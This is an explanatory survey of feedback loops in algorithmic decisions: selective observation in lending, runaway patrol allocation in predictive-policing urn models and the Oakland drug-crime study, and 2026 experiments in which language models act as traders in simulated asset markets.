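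Liu and colleagues suggest that the lender could instead raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible without giving up more than a fixed amount of profit. It would then lend to people whose chance of repaying is between 2/3 and 0.8, who benefit from loans that lose the lender money, but not to people whom a loan would hurt. The lender would need to forecast accurately how a loan affects the borrower. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that keeps the probability of choosing a model with unfair long-term effects below a limit set by the user. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that such methods estimate these effects from data on the outcomes of earlier decisions. A lender would have to collect this data before using the methods.

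Another weakness of the model is that it assumes a borrower's credit score does not itself affect repayment. Liu and colleagues mention that an application can lower a person's score slightly, but set this aside as small compared with the effect of a default. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, found that even a small drop can matter. They used a 14-day cut-off that affects how many credit inquiries count against a borrower. One more counted inquiry lowers the score by five points on average. This raised defaults over two years by 3.2 percentage points among people who already had black marks on their records, but did not raise them among people with clean records.

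Duarte and Fonseca also show that the company producing the scores may have no reason to prevent these defaults. It would want to limit them if it aimed for accurate forecasts, but if it aims to separate defaulters from everyone else, each default that a low score causes makes the scores look more successful.

### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

The profit rule uses an estimate of p. Because of selective observation, the lender can correct that estimate only for people it lends to. Suppose the lender with the 0.8 threshold estimates that people with short credit histories repay with probability 0.7. If the true probability is 0.9, lending to them would be profitable, but the lender never finds this out because it refuses them all.

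Rejected applicants also lose a chance to build a credit record. In *Bias isn't the only problem with credit scores* (MIT Technology Review, 2021), the economist Laura Blattner said that part of the population "never gets the chance to build up the data needed" for a later loan. She and Scott Nelson had found that credit scores are less precise for minority and low-income applicants, whose credit files contain less data.

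A lender can break this loop by approving some applicants whom its rule would refuse. With the $100 loans at 10 per cent interest, each loan to the short-history group loses $5 on average if the estimated repayment probability of 0.7 is right, and earns $5 on average if the true probability is 0.9. A test of 100 loans would therefore have an expected loss of $500 at 0.7 or an expected profit of $500 at 0.9. The lender could then lend to the group routinely if more than 80 of the 100 borrowers repay. If the true probability is 0.7, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that this many will. If it is 0.9, the chance that 80 or fewer will repay is well below 1 per cent.

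A test of ten loans would risk only $50, but its result would depend much more on luck. If the lender required at least nine repayments, it would wrongly accept a group with a repayment probability of 0.7 about 15 per cent of the time and wrongly reject a group with a probability of 0.9 about 26 per cent of the time.

The larger test can be worthwhile even for a lender that doubts it will succeed. Suppose another 1,000 people from the group will apply next year. If they repay with probability 0.9, lending to them earns $5,000, on top of the $500 from the test. If the estimate of 0.7 was right, the lender loses $500 on the test. The test pays for itself, on average, if the lender thinks there is at least a one in twelve chance that the repayment probability is 0.9 rather than 0.7.

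Tests are less attractive for groups close to the threshold. For example, a group might repay with probability 0.78 or 0.82. At 0.78, the lender loses only $1 a loan on average, but it needs about 1,600 loans to reduce the chance of a wrong conclusion about the group to 2 or 3 per cent. It also stands to gain only $1 a loan.

The test also harms some borrowers. If the estimate of 0.7 is right, the 100 test borrowers gain 7.5 points on average, but about 30 of them default and lose 150 points each. The lender also has to choose the applicants at random, because if loan officers pick the ones who look most promising, it learns little about the rest. Where lenders share credit records, a test borrower who repays becomes more attractive to rivals that paid nothing for the test, so each lender has some reason to wait for another to do the testing.

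### When lenders use the same model

A person refused by one lender can usually try another, but this helps only if the second lender does not make the same mistake. Suppose two lenders each refuse 10 per cent of the applicants who would repay. If their errors are independent, both lenders refuse only 1 per cent of these applicants. If they use the same model and the same data, both refuse the same 10 per cent. But shared errors also keep out some borrowers who would default. If each lender approves 10 per cent of these borrowers, 19 per cent of them can get a loan from at least one lender when the errors are independent, and 10 per cent when the errors are identical.

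Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that firms sharing an algorithm can make worse decisions on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. Their model is about hiring, though they also have loan applicants in mind. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm uses either its own staff's ranking or a more accurate ranking from an algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate. If both use the algorithm and it has mistakenly ranked a weak candidate second, the firm that chooses second hires that person, whereas its own staff would have given it an independent judgement.

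The proof needs two conditions. One is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on each list is better on average than the second. The other is that the firm choosing second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival then leaves better candidates available.

If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as the staff and one firm uses it, the other does better with its own staff, because an independent ranking is worth more than a copy. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the other firm does equally well with either. At that point, if both firms use the algorithm, their hires are worth the same in total as a first choice by staff plus a second choice by staff after a rival has used the algorithm. If neither firm uses it, the total is a first choice by staff plus a second choice by staff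 after a rival has used its own staff. This total is larger, because a rival using its less accurate staff leaves better candidates. If the algorithm then improves very slightly more, both firms will adopt it, even though both would do better if neither did.

Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate modest losses from sharing an algorithm. In an example with three candidates, the total value of the people hired is about 4 per cent lower when both firms use the algorithm than when both use their staff. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The effect also depends on how ranking errors arise. In one standard model, sharing makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff, the firms are better off sharing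 it.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But the total value of hires can stay high even if every firm rejects the same person, so neither paper shows how much sharing harms individual applicants.

### When refused applicants move on to dearer lenders

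Lenders differ from the firms in the hiring model because they can approve many people and charge them different interest rates. *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2025) models a credit market in which good borrowers always repay and bad ones always default. Borrowers also differ in opacity, meaning how hard it is to tell which type they are. Borrowers apply first to the lender with the lowest rate and, after each refusal, to one that charges a higher rate.

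Lenders can pay for more precise screening, but they still misjudge some of the same borrowers. In a simple version of the model, a lender with precision α correctly judges every borrower whose opacity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below (1 + α)/2. A lender with α = 0 is right about everyone below 0.5, and one with α = 0.6 is right about everyone below 0.8. Both are wrong about everyone above 0.8, so they both refuse the good borrowers there and mistake the bad ones for good.

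The market then splits into three parts. Traditional lenders do basic screening and charge a low rate. High-tech lenders spend more on screening and charge higher rates, which rise the harder a borrower is to assess. The remaining lenders do not screen and charge the highest rates. Good borrowers who are hard to assess pay these rates even though they are certain to repay.

Borrowers whom cheaper lenders reject pay so much because many of the others left with them default. Suppose a lender that does not screen needs to get back $105 for every $100 it lends, and recovers nothing from defaulters. If 90 per cent of its customers repay, it has to charge about 17 per cent interest. If only 70 per cent do, it has to charge 50 per cent. So when a cheaper lender gets better at finding good borrowers, the people it rejects may have to pay more. Conversely, when a cheaper lender approves a bad borrower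 by mistake, the other lenders are left with one fewer.

In October 2026 the same three economists published a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that compares overlapping errors with independent ones. According to Market Business News, it keeps lenders equally accurate at each level of precision, so only the overlap changes. Rates and services vary fairly smoothly across the market when errors are independent, but the three-part split appears when they overlap. Overlapping errors can lower the rate at a given level of screening skill, yet the average borrower may pay more because more lending happens at high rates.

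The average interest rate can rise even when each rate falls, if more borrowers pay the higher one. In a made-up example, 80 borrowers pay 6 per cent and 20 pay 20 per cent, so the average is 8.8 per cent. If the rates fall to 5 and 18 per cent but 40 of the 100 borrowers now pay the higher one, the average rises to 10.2 per cent.

Everyone eventually gets a loan in the paper's basic model, so overlapping errors make credit more expensive for some people but don't stop them from borrowing. This assumes that some lenders will lend to anyone at a high enough interest rate. A legal limit on rates could remove those lenders, and some borrowers might then get no loan. The model also assumes that a higher rate never causes a default, which probably makes the most expensive loans look less harmful than they are.

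Better screening can help or hurt the borrowers who are hardest to assess. In their 2025 draft, Farboodi and colleagues represent AI as a technology that new lenders use to judge these borrowers more cheaply. The new lenders take customers from lenders that do not screen, which then have to cut their rates to lend out all their money. In the model, open banking, in which banks share customer data, instead makes it cheaper to screen borrowers who are already fairly easy to assess. The hardest to assess still benefit if open banking covers only the very easiest borrowers, but they end up worse off if it covers a wider range. These results are short-term because existing lenders in the model cannot change their technology when new ones arrive.

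The favourable result for AI also assumes that new technology can identify good borrowers with unusual records. Blattner and Nelson's work gives reason to doubt this, because they traced the imprecise scores to sparse data, which a better algorithm cannot fix by itself, as MIT Technology Review reported. A lender would need new information about these people, such as rent records or the results of test loans.

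The damage to the pool of applicants can also build up over time. In Fishman, Parker and Straub's *A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards* (2020), each bank decides whether to pay to screen out unprofitable borrowers. When one bank screens more strictly, the future pool of borrowers gets worse for all banks, which gives them more reason to screen strictly. This can make a temporary downturn deeper and longer, even though each bank is only trying to avoid bad loans.

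## Models of police patrols guided by past records

Selective observation is a problem for police forces as well as lenders. Software that plans patrols from officers' past discoveries may keep choosing the same district, whether or not it has more crime. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) used a model of coloured balls in an urn to work out how extreme this effect can become in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

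### Drawing a ball to choose a district

In one model, a single officer covers two districts, North and South. An urn holds balls that represent the police records, red for North and black for South. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the district of that colour. The share of red balls is therefore the chance that North gets the next patrol. If the officer discovers a crime, an extra ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

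The urn starts with one red ball and one black, so the first patrol is equally likely to go to either district. If it goes to North and the officer discovers a crime, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and North's chance of getting the next patrol is 2/3. Another discovery there raises it to 3/4, and a third raises it to 4/5. If a patrol discovers nothing, the urn doesn't change. When crime is equally common in both districts, there is a 50 per cent chance that the first three discoveries all come from the same district, compared with 25 per cent if a coin toss decided every patrol.

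As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the shares less, and they settle. If the two districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a district's final share of patrols is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 per cent. So half the time, one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

Police forces usually start with years of records, so the outcome depends less on early luck and more on those records. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 30 black ones, North's final share will average 2/3 and will rarely differ from that by more than ten percentage points. An old imbalance in the records therefore persists even if crime is equal, though on average it does not grow.

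The imbalance in patrols does grow when crime rates differ. In Ensign and colleagues' example, a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime in one district (North) and an 11 per cent chance in the other (South). In the long run, South gets practically all the patrols. Every ball is equally likely to be drawn, but a drawn black ball, which stands for South, adds a copy of itself 11 per cent of the time, while a red one, for North, does so only 10 per cent of the time. The two colours grow like savings accounts with different interest rates, where the account with the higher rate eventually holds nearly all the money.

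But the theoretical limit can take a very long time to reach. To go from equal numbers to nine black balls for every red one, the number of black balls would have to grow about 31-billion-fold (9 to the power of 11). If South's rate were 20 per cent, it would have to grow only 81-fold. For districts with almost the same crime rate, luck and history therefore matter much more in practice than the theoretical limit.

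Whether the limit is a failure depends on the goal. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, which would give South 11 of every 21 patrols. But an officer who wants to discover as many crimes as possible should always go to South. The runaway result is the best possible one for that objective, and North's loss of patrols is a side effect.

### Adding the crimes that residents report

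Residents report crimes wherever the officer happens to be, so these reports don't depend on the patrols. The urn can include them by giving reported incidents a weight w and discovered incidents a weight 1 − w. In the long run, South's share of the patrols, s, must equal its share of the new balls. If the crime rates are a in North and b in South, and both kinds of record match them, then

s = b[w + (1 − w)s] / {b[w + (1 − w)s] + a[w + (1 − w)(1 − s)]}.

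The table solves this for two pairs of crime rates.

| Crime rates, North and South | South's share of crime | South's patrols, discovered incidents only | South's patrols, reports weighted at 10% | South's patrols, reports weighted at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52% | 100% | 62% | 54% |
| 10% and 20% | 67% | 100% | 91% | 73% |

Reported incidents prevent the complete takeover, because reports from North's residents keep adding red balls even when no officer visits. With equal weights, the remaining error is small for districts with similar crime rates and moderate for the others. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that the error never quite disappears, and that it is larger where the rates differ, which is where a forecast would be most useful. Their result also depends on residents in both districts reporting crime at its true rate.

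### Counting some discoveries for less

The correction starts from the observation that a district's discoveries depend on both its crime rate and its number of patrols. South's discoveries arrive at a rate of sb and North's at (1 − s)a. Now keep each South discovery with probability 1 − s and each North discovery with probability s. The rates at which new balls arrive become

s(1 − s)b for South and s(1 − s)a for North.

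The factor s(1 − s) is the same for both, so new balls arrive in the ratio b to a, the ratio of the crime rates. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding a new ball only if the two colours differ.

If a force sends 900 patrols to North and 100 to South, and each patrol has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime, it will discover on average 90 crimes in North and 10 in South. The correction keeps a tenth of the North records and nine-tenths of the South records, which leaves 9 in each district and discards 82 of the 100. The force could instead keep every record and divide each district's count by its share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 and 10/0.1, or 100 for both. Survey statisticians have long used this second method when some people were more likely to be sampled than others.

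Either version requires knowing how likely each patrol was, and every district must have some chance of getting one. That is a problem for software that simply lists the riskiest places. *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (Brantingham, 2018) describes an algorithm that estimates the risk at every small site in a city and picks the top few for officers to visit. A site that never makes the list produces no discoveries, and no weighting can correct for that. The force would have to send some patrols at random, much as a lender can test a few applicants whom its rule would refuse.

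The correction also assumes that officers are equally good at discovering crime everywhere. If they discover a larger share of offences in one district, the corrected records will still overstate crime there. Crime rates in the model are fixed, so patrols never prevent crime. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution may stop working if records do not track true crime rates, and cite evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

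### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, showed what software could do with one city's actual records. They ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large US vendor of crime-prediction software, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the crime rate at a place and time t as

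μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the place's usual rate and each past crime, at time tᵢ, adds a temporary increase. The number θ measures how many further crimes one crime tends to set off, and ω how quickly the effect fades. Race is not an input.

To judge the forecasts, the researchers estimated drug crime without using police data. They combined a synthetic population that matched Oakland's make-up with a 2011 national survey on drug use. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents than in the rest of Oakland.

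For each day of 2011, the algorithm flagged the places with the highest predicted rates, mostly places already over-represented in the records. Police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. Lum said in Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* that "the algorithm did exactly what we asked". The disparity comes from using recorded drug crime as a proxy for actual drug crime, and it would arise even without a feedback loop.

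In a second simulation, the researchers added a feedback loop. They increased the number of recorded crimes by 20 per cent wherever the algorithm sent officers, and fed the extra crimes into the next forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted and untargeted places then widened over the year. The researchers chose the 20 per cent figure themselves, so the simulation shows the direction of the loop's effect but not how strong it would be in Oakland.

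A weakness of the drug-use estimate is that it assumes people use drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum argues that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. She also points out that the loop would appear even if the estimate were wrong. However, the comparison between Black and white residents does depend on the estimate.

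Ensign and colleagues reused these data to test their correction. They compared the area that had the most recorded incidents with the runner-up, and with a random area that had far fewer. The first area had 609 recorded incidents and the random one had 7, but their estimated drug use was 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. In proportion to drug use, the first area should have received 61 per cent of the patrols. An urn that used only discovered incidents, and gradually lost old ones, eventually sent every patrol to the first area. With the correction, the urn sent close to 61 per cent there. PredPol's algorithm gave widely different results from one simulated year to the next, even when its input included reported incidents. After the researchers filtered that input in the same way, the forecasts stayed around the right share but were still noisy.

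No officer patrolled according to these predictions. The law professor Andrew Ferguson, in an article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, called the Oakland study hypothetical because the city did not use PredPol. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that later audited PredPol's predictions for real police departments, also says the study involved no actual predictions.

### The developers' reply, and who reports crime

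PredPol's defenders had a more substantial objection. Ferguson wrote that the software did not predict drug crimes or use arrests, because the company knew the results would be discriminatory. PredPol (2019) said its information came directly from victims and consisted of the type, place, time and case number of each incident.

In the urn model, relying only on reported incidents means setting w to 1. South's share of patrols then equals its share of reports, which removes the runaway loop. The company's description is therefore a good answer to that problem if it is accurate, but it is less clear that victims supply all the data. Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, lists four ways police learn of a burglary, and in three of them an officer notices something first. Leaving out drug crime removes the offences whose detection depends most on where officers look, but a burglary that an officer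 comes across may still enter the records. Lum says the Oakland data also included incidents that led to no arrest, and that the data were very similar to what PredPol uses.

Victims' reports can also mislead without a feedback loop. If two districts each have 100 burglaries, but victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other, software that relies on the reports will rate the first district as twice as dangerous. If there are only enough officers for one district, the second gets none. Ensign and colleagues' correction cannot help, because it adjusts for the number of patrols, which did not cause the missing reports.

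Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues tested the effect of unequal crime reporting in a 2021 simulation of Bogotá. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes how the simulation worked. Akpinar's team generated artificial crimes to match each district's victimisation rate, then deleted some according to how often victims there report crime. Districts with low reporting received fewer predicted hotspots than their crime warranted. This happened with both a self-exciting model like PredPol's and a simple moving average, so switching between the two would not have solved the problem. No simulated officers acted on the forecasts, so unequal reporting was enough to cause the error.

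Brantingham had already argued that under-reporting makes a place look safer and may leave it with too few patrols. Victims there would then get less protection, whereas in Oakland the harm would have fallen on people policed more than their conduct justified. He also cites a US survey in which white victims were less likely to report crimes than Black and Latino victims. Nationally, that would push patrols towards Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but a national average is weak evidence about any one city.

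Other research shows why. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews evidence that people report more crime when they see the police as just and legitimate. One study it cites found that residents of poorer neighbourhoods were less willing to report crime, but a later one found this only among men. Police also decide which complaints to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where police were more likely to accept complaints from middle-class residents and tended to reject those from white working-class residents. People in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

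Someone who knew each district's reporting rate could estimate its total crime by dividing its reports by that rate, as researchers have done with arrests and estimated arrest rates. But Lum and Isaac note that victim surveys give national estimates and that no representative record of all crime exists at the local level. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) instead compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. Auditors can use an unusual profile to decide where to look, but according to the paper, it is not an estimate of missing crime.

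### Patrols that prevent crime, and forces with few officers

In the urn model and the Oakland simulation, sending more officers can only add to the records. Real patrols may also prevent crimes, which reduces the records. The larger effect depends on the offence. If victims report 50 per cent of burglaries and patrols discover 2 per cent of the rest, patrols raise the recorded share from 50 to 51 per cent. If patrols also prevent more than about 2 per cent of burglaries, the records fall and the software will tend to send officers elsewhere. If the public reports only 2 per cent of drug offences and patrols discover 20 per cent of the rest, the recorded share rises from 2 to almost 22 per cent, and patrols would have to prevent about nine offences in ten before the records fell. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that PredPol's decision to leave out drug crime matters more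 than its critics allowed.

Deterrence can also cause problems if the data arrive late. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (Hao, Mily and colleagues, 2026) simulates burglars who are drawn to attractive targets and to the areas around recent break-ins. A fixed number of officers move towards places with high recorded crime, and burglary becomes less likely where they gather. However, the records lag behind the burglaries. If the typical delay is ten days, for example, each daily update combines one-tenth of that day's burglary figure with nine-tenths of the previous recorded figure.

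With a long enough delay, crime in the model never settles. Officers go to places where burglary was high some time ago, and hotspots move, split and merge while the overall level of crime rises and falls. In the model, getting data to officers sooner steadied crime more than adding officers did. The side effect here is instability, and no district gets all the patrols permanently. But these officers respond to the true number of burglaries, after a delay, so the model leaves out the selective observation that drives the urn model. Hao and colleagues also show maps of Chicago from 2025 in which burglary hotspots shifted between two quarters, but they present the maps as motivation for the model, not as a test of it.

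*Global Bifurcations and Pattern Formation in Target-Offender-Guardian Crime Models* (2025) reviews a model in which sending police away from the most attractive targets, contrary to the basic idea of hotspot policing, stopped the oscillations. It did so by making the hotspots stable, which does not necessarily reduce crime.

A shortage of officers can create hotspots by itself. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Chapman and colleagues spread artificial crimes at random over a map and sent police only to the ten places that PredPol's algorithm ranked highest. Clear hotspots emerged within 48 simulated days, although no place was more dangerous than any other. None emerged when the researchers switched off the feedback. Chapman's team blamed the algorithm, but Semsar and colleagues reply that the limit of ten places could have had the same effect. Even if all places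 had equal scores, only ten could receive police and produce new discoveries.

Semsar and colleagues' own simulation uses real crime records from Baltimore. On each of 300 days, a program distributes either 40 or 400 officers among the city's neighbourhoods. One officer has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, two have a 75 per cent chance, and so on. Residents also report 40 per cent of crimes in half the settings and none in the other half. The researchers compare PredPol's algorithm with the older practice of mapping where crimes have clustered, using either the past month's records or a longer history.

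The older methods produced feedback loops too. Patrols guided by PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in five they had the smallest gap between the average shares of police that Black and white neighbourhoods received. However, the algorithm's bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some settings patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the city and the type of crime.

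The Baltimore model leaves out deterrence and applies the same 40 per cent reporting rate to every neighbourhood, so it cannot show the bias found in Bogotá. Both it and *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing* (Barman and Barman, 2026) vary the number of officers. Barman and Barman found that their results were more sensitive to that number than to how far each officer could see or how often residents reported crime. They also tried to remove bias by training on artificial records, but this only partly evened out detection rates.

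## Laboratory tests of language models as traders and loan officers

The Q-learning traders described earlier learned only from the results of their own past trades. A language model has already been trained on a large amount of text, including finance textbooks and accounts of old bubbles, and it trades according to written instructions. Researchers can test commercial models directly by giving them play money to trade in an artificial market, or mortgage applications to judge. Several groups ran such market experiments in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Language models kept the price close to the asset's true value in one market, but some of them drove it to more than ten times that value in another.

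### Traders who know roughly what the asset is worth

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 a third of the way through and drops to 90 after two-thirds. Its price rises when traders buy more than they sell and falls when they sell more than they buy. The researchers began with only noise traders, then replaced a growing share of them with copies of one language model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

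With all three models, the price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. When every trader was a language model, the gap was still about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. Gemini placed the largest orders for a given mispricing and Sonnet placed the smallest, which explains the ranking.

More accurate prices are a beneficial side effect because they help other investors. But in every round, each language model received an estimate of the asset's fair value with only some noise added, which real investors don't get. The experiment shows that the models will act on a good estimate when given one, which is much easier than working out what a company is worth.

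### When the same traders make prices worse

The benefit disappeared when Ross and colleagues gave all the traders the same misleading commentary. Each trader read eight remarks about the market in every round. When the remarks were generic and pointed in different directions, the models still kept the price near the true value. But when, according to all eight remarks, the fair-value estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high and traders should use a lower figure, the average pricing error grew with the share of language models. In a market of only language models, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders.

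Suppose the price is 100 when the true value jumps to 120. A trader who takes 27.5 per cent off the new value estimates the asset at 87 and sells, although it is worth 20 more than its price. All the language models read the same remarks, so their mistakes do not cancel out, and each additional model pushes the price further the wrong way. Only 54 per cent of Haiku's orders, 68 per cent of Gemini's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100 per cent for each model when the remarks were mixed.

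This was a harsh test because all eight remarks agreed in every round, and the traders had only the estimate that the remarks disputed to weigh against them. Ross and colleagues also ran each setting only three times. The result shows that the models can be persuaded to abandon a correct estimate, but real news is rarely so unanimous for so long.

Volatility also rose with the share of language models, even when the remarks were mixed. Part of this increase is harmless, because a price that follows a jump in value from 100 to 120 moves more than one that doesn't.

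### How alike the models' trades are

The claim in the paper's title, that better models can add risk, comes from a test outside the simulated market. Ross and colleagues showed seven models the same 64 market situations, which differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They estimated how strongly each model's orders responded to the price gap, subtracted that response, and compared what was left of the orders.

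These leftovers were more alike between two models that scored well on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, not trading, than between two that scored worse. Having the same maker made no measurable difference, so an investor who spreads money across several AI providers may get less variety than expected.

The similarity matters because shared leftovers survive averaging. If each model's leftover has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the average over N models has variance

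(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the number of models grows, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so ρ was a little under 0.5. Ten such models reduce the variance to about 0.011, and even a thousand cannot reduce it below 0.010. If the leftovers were unrelated, ten models would reduce it to 0.002.

However, Ross and colleagues accept that a leftover is not necessarily a mistake. Two models that both buy less when analysts are pessimistic will have correlated leftovers, and both may be right. The evidence that capability drives the similarity is also weaker than it looks, because the 21 pairs of models come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could account for much of the pattern.

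The market simulation did not directly test the title's claim either. Each market contained copies of a single model, and the researchers did not vary the number of traders to see whether the risk stops falling. They say this test still needs to be done.

### Traders who have to guess what others expect

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found much less stable behaviour in a market where the price depends on the traders' own forecasts. They recreated a 2008 laboratory experiment with human participants. Six participants each advise a pension fund and forecast an asset's price over 50 periods. The asset pays an average of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so it is worth 3/0.05, or 60. The price in each period is

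(average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. But if five participants keep forecasting 200 and one keeps forecasting 60, the price is about 171. Participants earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price, and nothing if they miss by 7 or more. The participant who knows the true value is 60 therefore earns nothing, and would earn more by joining the others.

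The researchers ran this market with six copies of the same model, and tested 15 models this way. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods, which happened in five of the six markets with human participants. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, produced a bubble in every run, and a fifth did so in 40 per cent of runs. The other ten never produced one, and three of them (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash) forecast 60 or very close to it throughout.

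Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when a model is good enough to extrapolate an accelerating trend, but not so good that it calculates the true value and sticks to it. In support of this, Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

More worryingly, a market of six different models produced a bubble in about half of 50 runs, even though only two of the models produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. Some bubbles began after 25 calm periods. A firm that tested each model separately would have expected most of them to be harmless.

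This can be reconciled with Ross and colleagues' concern that traders are too similar, because variety stabilises a market only if different mistakes cancel out. In *Machine Spirits*, the traders react to one another through the price. Two aggressive forecasters can start a trend, and the others then earn more by following it than by staying at 60.

Saxena and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash separately, each in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both began at 60 and then switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini did so cautiously, earned about 320 per period and made bubbles form more slowly. Gemini's written explanations show that it tried to predict the other participants' forecasts. It earned about 535 per period and made the bubbles sharper. After the peak, the price halved in about six periods, compared with almost nine in a market of six Qwen models.

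The most successful participant therefore added to the volatility, which its objective did not include. However, that objective was accurate forecasting rather than trading profit, and nobody in this market bought or sold anything. Gemini may also have had an unfair advantage, because it sometimes referred to the price formula, which the researchers had not given it, and it recognised the 2008 experiment when they asked.

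### Bubbles that change with the instructions

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had language models place buy and sell orders and instructed them to maximise their earnings. In each market, 20 copies of one model traded over 20 periods. The asset was always worth 14, which the traders could work out from the dividends and the interest rate. Ouyang and Sui tested fourteen models, most of them older than those in the other experiments.

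The results varied widely, even between versions of the same model. Llama 3.1 70B typically priced the asset about 10.7 away from its value of 14, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, was off by only about 0.2. (These figures are the square roots of the paper's average squared errors.) In markets split evenly between two models, mispricing often fell between the levels the two produced alone, but in some it was as bad as in the worse model's own market.

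Ouyang and Sui then changed the instructions for every trader at once. Bubbles grew when traders were encouraged to chase rising prices and resell to later buyers, and shrank when traders were told to pay less attention to recent trends and focus on the asset's constant value. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require the second kind of instruction in commercial trading agents.

The experiment makes that proposal look more promising than it is. The calming instruction pointed traders to the right answer, which in this market was a fixed number that anyone could calculate, but no such number exists for a real share. A trader can also profit from a bubble by selling before it bursts, so a firm that cares only about profit has a reason to write the opposite instruction.

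Language models do not always behave as their instructions describe. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, gave 32 agents different personalities and had them trade five US shares at 2024 prices. Every ten trading days, each agent could switch between trading on price trends and trading on company accounts. Agents told to dislike losses behaved accordingly with all four models tested, but agents told to follow the crowd did so measurably more than the rest with only one of the four. A simulation that relies on such personalities may therefore misjudge how much real investors would follow the crowd.

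### Haggling over the last cent

Language models can also make a market worse by trading too little. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. It has 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each of whom may trade one unit per round. Each buyer has a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, ranging from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. In theory, six trades take place at $2, for a combined gain of $7.50. No trader knows this in advance, but Smith's human traders came close to it within five rounds.

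Struski and colleagues replaced the people with copies of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3.1 Pro and told them to maximise profit. In each round, the program picked a trader at random up to 300 times, each time letting it post a price or accept someone else's. The table gives the results for the fifth and last round, averaged over ten runs for each model. The fourth column shows how far prices typically were from $2, as a percentage.

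| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |

GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human result and was the only model whose prices moved fairly steadily towards $2 over the five rounds. The GPT-5.4 traders left close to $4.80 of the possible $7.50 unclaimed in the fourth round and about $2.50 in the last.

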